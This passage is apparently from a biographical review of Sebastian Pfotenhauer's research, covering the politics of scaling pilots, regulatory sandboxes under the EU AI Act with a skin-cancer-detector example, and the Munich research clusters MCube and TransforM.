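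For this reason the roadmap offers questions rather than a standard recipe. They are grouped under seven headings, such as who will take part, who holds which powers and how the new site differs from the old one. The questions are sensible, and officials can use them. But the roadmap also suggests that funders might make the assessment compulsory, which could easily produce the box-ticking it criticises. Readers also cannot check the composite cases against real projects. Because the roadmap sorts its findings by problem, it includes less than one would hope on how co-creation differs between countries such as Denmark and Spain, which was a large part of the reason for comparing countries.

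### Why growth is a political choice

The anthropologist Anna Tsing defined scalability as the ability to expand without changing the nature of what one does. *The politics of scaling* (Pfotenhauer, Laurent and colleagues, 2021) argued that something always changes when a successful pilot expands. Using autonomous cars beyond a test site, for example, takes more than extra vehicles and data. Towns may have to alter their roads, policing and planning, and people who never took part in the test must adapt. Scaling is political because somebody decides whether these changes are worthwhile and who pays for them.

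The article compares three cases. The first is the ride-hailing company Uber, which ran at a loss for years to reach 900 cities in 85 countries, expecting monopoly profits later. The second is EUREF, the living lab mentioned earlier. The third is the use of randomised trials in development economics, where researchers give a treatment to one group, compare that group with another and expand whatever works. MIT's Poverty Action Lab, a leader in this field, reported that programmes expanded after such trials had reached more than 400 million people.

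Pfotenhauer and colleagues found the same habits in all three. The wish to grow affects which problems people choose to solve. City traffic could be blamed on too few buses or too many private cars, but Uber defined the problem as a poor match between drivers and passengers, which an app can fix anywhere. Electric cars likewise seem a more plausible response to climate change than redesigning cities for less driving, partly because they are easier to multiply. Local experiments then provide proof that a solution works and give it a head start over its rivals. Finally, investors and governments pay now for benefits they expect later, so the promise of growth becomes valuable in itself. The people in the experiments share the risks but rarely help decide what counts as a benefit.

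This matters for the timing of regulation. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unclear, but difficult to change by the time they are clear. Pfotenhauer and his colleagues wanted public scrutiny before, during and after expansion. They objected to growth so fast that it closes off alternatives before anyone has discussed them. They did not oppose scaling as such or consider small projects inherently better.

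The Uber case supports this argument best. The development trials fit less well, because a randomised trial has a comparison group and can show that a treatment failed, which is what Engels and colleagues found missing from test beds. The article reports serious criticisms of these trials, including doubts about consent and about whether results hold elsewhere, and acknowledges that better health and school attendance are important achievements. But a deworming programme may be worth expanding even if it leaves the causes of poverty untouched, and comparing it with a company seeking a monopoly makes that harder to see.

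The work also offers little practical guidance. Pfotenhauer and colleagues asked how public engagement with a company like Facebook could have kept pace as the company grew from a student dormitory to 2.5 billion users, but they left the question open. Others have found the argument useful as a warning. *A Cross-Disciplinary Analysis of the Complexities of Scaling Up eHealth Innovation* (2024) cites it for the view that any account of smooth expansion probably leaves out some people's perspectives.

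### "Better innovation" and its limits

By 2023 Pfotenhauer thought policymakers had started to listen and were shifting from wanting more innovation to wanting better innovation, with more attention to who gains, who loses and what kind of future it creates. He identified three STS ideas that had spread and matched each with a controversy from 2018.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users, had made it hard to deny that technologies are political. The death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona had shown that a trial on public roads is an experiment on society. The third idea was that innovation has to suit local culture. Pfotenhauer's example was the EU's new data protection law, which set "European values" against the fear of falling behind the United States and China.

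His strongest evidence was a 2019 OECD recommendation on responsible innovation in neurotechnology, which covers devices that record or influence brain activity. The OECD, which had mostly promoted innovation for economic growth, asked governments and companies to deal with social concerns early. Pfotenhauer and Frahm had worked with OECD staff on a 2019 paper about responsible innovation in neurotechnology companies, and Pfotenhauer later co-wrote an article in *Nature Biotechnology* on involving the private sector.

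Much of the interest seemed short-lived to Pfotenhauer, with people asking for toolkits and quick fixes. He feared that responsibility would become a formality in funding applications, and that engineers might welcome social scientists mainly to calm a controversy or speed up the acceptance of a product. Still, his department was receiving more requests from engineers than it could handle, and he thought it better to take part.

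The evidence for a wider shift is tied to Pfotenhauer's own work and university. He had worked on neurotechnology with the OECD, the requests came from his own university, and he had written several of the *Research Policy* articles he cited. These examples show that STS researchers can get a hearing, which is a real change if the field was as marginal as he describes. It is harder to say whether anyone builds a different technology as a result, since the town that bought sensors for its bins did so after holding a workshop.

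## AI regulation and two large research centres, 2021–2026

Pfotenhauer's work on test beds had left open how to protect people who live or work where others are testing a new technology. He took up this problem in AI law with two lawyers, Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger. *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act* (2023) examines the EU's draft rules for regulatory sandboxes. The article grew out of the SCALINGS project and formed part of Buocz's dissertation on human responsibility for robots and AI systems, according to the University of Vienna's publication notice, also titled *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act* (2023).

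### How a sandbox works

The three authors used AI systems that detect skin cancer as their test case. Such a system compares a picture of a patient's skin with patterns learned from earlier images. It may do well on stored images but worse in a clinic with different cameras, lighting and patients, so it needs testing in practice. If it misses a tumour, the patient may get treatment too late, and a false alarm can lead to needless surgery.

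Under the AI Act as the EU eventually passed it, a company with such a system would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company applies to a national authority, which checks whether it meets the criteria for admission.
2. The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the tests, the time limit and the safeguards.
3. The company develops and tests the system while the authority advises it on the law and looks out for risks. The plan may allow tests under real conditions, such as in a clinic.
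4. If a serious risk appears, the company has to reduce it. If it cannot, the authority can suspend the test.
5. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its product complies with the Act.

Financial regulators were the first to use sandboxes. Some schemes grant temporary exemptions from the law, while others only give advice. The French data protection authority avoids calling its advisory scheme a "regulatory" sandbox because participants must still follow every rule. An AI Act sandbox is closer to the advisory kind, since the finished product has to meet the same requirements as any other.

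### The problems in the draft

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 allowed but did not require member states to set up AI sandboxes. It limited tests to a set period before the product went on sale and required the authority to stop a test if the company could not reduce a serious risk. Under certain conditions, companies could reuse personal data collected for another purpose if their system served an important public interest such as health. The draft left the criteria for admission and most of the procedure to later rules. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed making at least one sandbox compulsory in each country. ForHumanity's *Europe’s AI Sandboxes* (2023) compares the two versions.

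Buocz and colleagues saw considerable potential in sandboxes but found several legal problems. The draft did not clearly separate the EU's powers from those of its member states. This matters for a skin cancer detector because the safety rules for medical devices are EU law, while a national authority would run the sandbox. They also raised concerns about legality and equal treatment, because a company inside a sandbox receives advice that its competitors do not, and an authority needs a clear legal basis for treating them differently.

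The other two problems were liability and consent. Companies remained liable for any damage they caused to third parties during a test, even if they had followed the regulator's advice. Buocz and colleagues regarded this as a risk for innovators, though the same rule protects injured patients. The draft did not require companies to get informed consent from the people on whom they tested their systems.

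They recommended a more specific legal basis, modelled on established procedures such as clinical investigations of medical devices. In these investigations, the organiser submits a plan, an ethics committee reviews it, participants give informed consent, and there are arrangements to compensate anyone injured. This model would deal with several of the problems, and doctors and regulators already know how to use it.

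The proposal is convincing for medicine but harder to apply elsewhere. A job applicant, for example, may not feel free to refuse an experimental recruitment system. The AI Act covers both medical and recruitment systems, and one medical example cannot show how well the clinical model would suit other products. The authors could also assess the rules only as written, because the law did not yet exist.

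### Rules and deadlines in late 2026

The final AI Act of 2024 required every member state to have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the deadline shortly before it expired. The new deadline is 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Most rules for high-risk AI systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. If a country meets its deadline, a company with a skin cancer detector will therefore have about a year to use the sandbox before the rules apply.

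The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its text on 16 June 2026. The amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to open a sandbox at EU level, with priority for start-ups and smaller companies (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

Countries have been preparing in the meantime. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's Federal Network Agency describes a pilot project that simulates an AI sandbox and says it is also taking part in a European pilot called EUSAiR. The Commission has to issue common rules on admission, procedure and conditions, and its staff wrote a draft implementing regulation (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, submitted formal comments (2026) on the draft in March.

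The EU has also begun to promote regulatory sandboxes beyond AI. In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for them, and on 4 December the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on these principles. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that they include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and a request that governments keep the administrative burden low. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interpreted the non-binding proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Such exemptions loosen rules in a way that Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer had criticised in test beds.

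### Which objections remain

The final law best addresses the objection about equal treatment. A sandbox must be open to any provider that meets the criteria, and the common rules are meant to make those criteria similar across the EU. The legal basis is also much more detailed than in the draft. But *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that national sandboxes may still be uneven, so that companies choose between them. This would bring back unequal treatment, now between countries.

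The division of powers is still unclear, especially for medical products. The Commission has proposed separate sandboxes under medical-device law, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that the proposal does not explain how these would fit with the sandboxes under the AI Act. The company in the 2023 example might have to work out which of the two sandboxes it belongs in.

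A company still has to pay for damage it causes to others, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) confirms for tests under real conditions. However, it is safe from fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The lawmakers' compromise seems reasonable, because it removes the penalty for honest mistakes without leaving an injured person uncompensated. But FARI (2025), a Brussels research institute for AI, discusses doubts about whether the protection from fines is lawful.

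The objection about consent has received the least satisfactory answer. The Act requires informed consent for real-world tests outside a sandbox, according to *CHAPTER VI*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the articles. Inside a sandbox, the company and the authority agree on safeguards instead, which must be "appropriate" under the amended version in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The authority can insist on consent, and medical-device law already requires it for clinical investigations, so patients testing a skin cancer detector would probably have that protection. People subject to other kinds of AI depend more on what the authority negotiates.

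*MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, cites the article among studies that treat sandboxes as a form of governance as well as support for innovation. The paper also notes that regulators can learn from reports of serious incidents and from monitoring products already on sale. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reported critics' doubts about the sandboxes' effectiveness in May, before most of them had opened.

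### MCube

Pfotenhauer also coordinates MCube, a Munich research cluster on urban mobility that began work in 2021. The German federal research ministry funds it through Clusters4Future, a programme for regional innovation networks. Official figures for its budget range from 45 to 50 million euros.

In a 2025 TUM interview, *Studying socio-technical shocks in real time*, Pfotenhauer said that MCube had used "so-called sandboxes" to test new forms of mobility and ways of embedding them in society. These are closer to the living labs he had studied earlier than to regulatory sandboxes. The term can be misleading because German officials use *Reallabor* both for regulatory sandboxes and for sites where researchers try out changes in everyday life.

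In the summer of 2023, an MCube project on neighbourhoods with fewer cars held a trial in Kolumbusstraße, a residential street in Munich. It closed part of the street to cars and replaced parking spaces with turf, sand and raised beds. Children played there. Some residents welcomed the change, while others complained about the noise and the lost parking. The trial showed how people used the street, but one summer is too short to tell whether households would give up their cars.

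### TransforM

TransforM, the Munich Center for Transformative Technologies and Societal Change, is a larger attempt to bring social scientists and engineers together. On 22 May 2025 it won funding as one of 70 Clusters of Excellence, large research centres funded for seven years under the German Excellence Strategy. The German Research Foundation provides the money, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *TransforM Receives Funding as a Cluster of Excellence* (2025). Each cluster in this round receives 3 to 10 million euros a year.

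Pfotenhauer is the cluster's spokesperson. His co-spokespersons are Hanna Hottenrott, an innovation economist at TUM and the ZEW economic research institute in Mannheim, and Holger Patzelt, a professor of entrepreneurship at TUM. TUM leads the cluster with Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU), the Max Planck institute, the ifo Institute and ZEW. The official description, Exzellenzstrategie's *TransforM*, also lists the Munich School of Political Science. The cooperation partners include the Deutsches Museum, Munich's museum of science and technology, and UnternehmerTUM, a centre for start-ups.

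The TransforM cluster starts from the complaint that social scientists often leave technology out of their theories, such as those of justice and democracy, while engineers treat social science as an afterthought. It plans to work in "tandems", in which social scientists take research questions from technical projects and feed their findings back into those projects. In the interview, Pfotenhauer described three new units that would put this into practice.

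**SCOPE** is a platform for joint projects with engineers. Pfotenhauer's example was autonomous driving across national borders, where both the rules and people's expectations change. Researchers on political culture, international standards and open data would study the question together with TUM engineers who develop the vehicles. About 20 experts would be available to give advice. One model he named was earlier TUM work on embedded ethics, in which ethicists join technical projects.

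**The real-time response team** would study a sudden shock while it is still happening. Pfotenhauer imagined about ten social scientists dropping their other work for several months to join experts in science, engineering and health. He thought the team could have made a difference at the start of the covid pandemic, when many researchers responded quickly but without much coordination. It could also study digital platforms before early choices become hard to reverse.

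The Public Technology Lab, planned with the Deutsches Museum, would give people in the Munich region a permanent way to take part in decisions about new technologies. Pfotenhauer wanted to avoid asking for the public's approval only once and too late. He also wanted to reach people who did not already attend university events, whom the co-creation projects in SCALINGS had often missed.

The response team is the most original of these ideas and probably the hardest to carry out. Somebody has to decide which events count as shocks, and ten researchers have to be able to set aside their teaching and other projects. Fast research also leaves less time to check results, which matters most when governments are about to act on them. The museum lab can give citizens a regular voice, but Pfotenhauer did not explain how their views would change what a laboratory or company builds.

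The funding period began in January 2026. ZEW's *TransforM* project page lists six researchers besides the coordinators Pfotenhauer and Patzelt, so at least one partner has staff on the project. SCOPE, the response team and the museum lab were still plans when Pfotenhauer described them in 2025.

### Statements on AI

Pfotenhauer made several remarks about AI in the same interview, mainly to explain why a centre like TransforM was necessary. He said that the ethics boards of large technology companies "frequently fail". He gave no examples, but a well-known one is the outside advisory council on AI that Google dissolved in 2019, about a week after announcing it. This case shows that such boards can be fragile, but a wider survey would be needed to show how often they fail.

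He also named the "ChatGPT moment" as one of the developments that keep surprising society. The history of the AI Act supports him, since the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers added one during the negotiations.

As a remedy, Pfotenhauer proposed that social scientists work close to the laboratory from the start of a project, even while the questions are highly speculative. He compared bringing them in as a formality to asking an AI professor to install a software update. He gave quantum computing as an example of a technology to study early, because nobody yet knows whether it will work or for whom.

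Early involvement should help where researchers have access. The engineers Pfotenhauer named as partners work at his own university, so a Munich social scientist can join their projects much more easily than those of OpenAI, the private American company that developed ChatGPT and keeps its most advanced models secret. TransforM may therefore have more influence on self-driving vehicles in Bavaria than on the AI systems that prompted the remark.

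Pfotenhauer was most pessimistic about politics. He said that raising questions of social justice, legitimacy and sustainability had become much harder than a few years earlier, because debates now revolved around military security and economic rivalry. He called this unfortunate and argued that Europe could gain a competitive advantage by combining economic strength with a fair and liveable society. This argument may appeal to governments worried about competition, but relying on it is risky, because the same governments would have a reason to drop fairness if it turned out to slow a technology down.

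Pfotenhauer saw one encouraging example in neurotechnology, where he had worked with the OECD. He thought developers of devices such as brain-computer interfaces had been more cautious and inclusive than those in genetic engineering, and had considered many social concerns earlier.

### Current posts

Pfotenhauer is Carl von Linde Professor of Innovation Research at the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology and deputy head of its STS department. He is the spokesperson of TransforM and coordinates MCube. He also works on RESET, a TUM master's programme on responsibility in science, engineering and technology, and sits on an advisory board of the Association of German Engineers (VDI).
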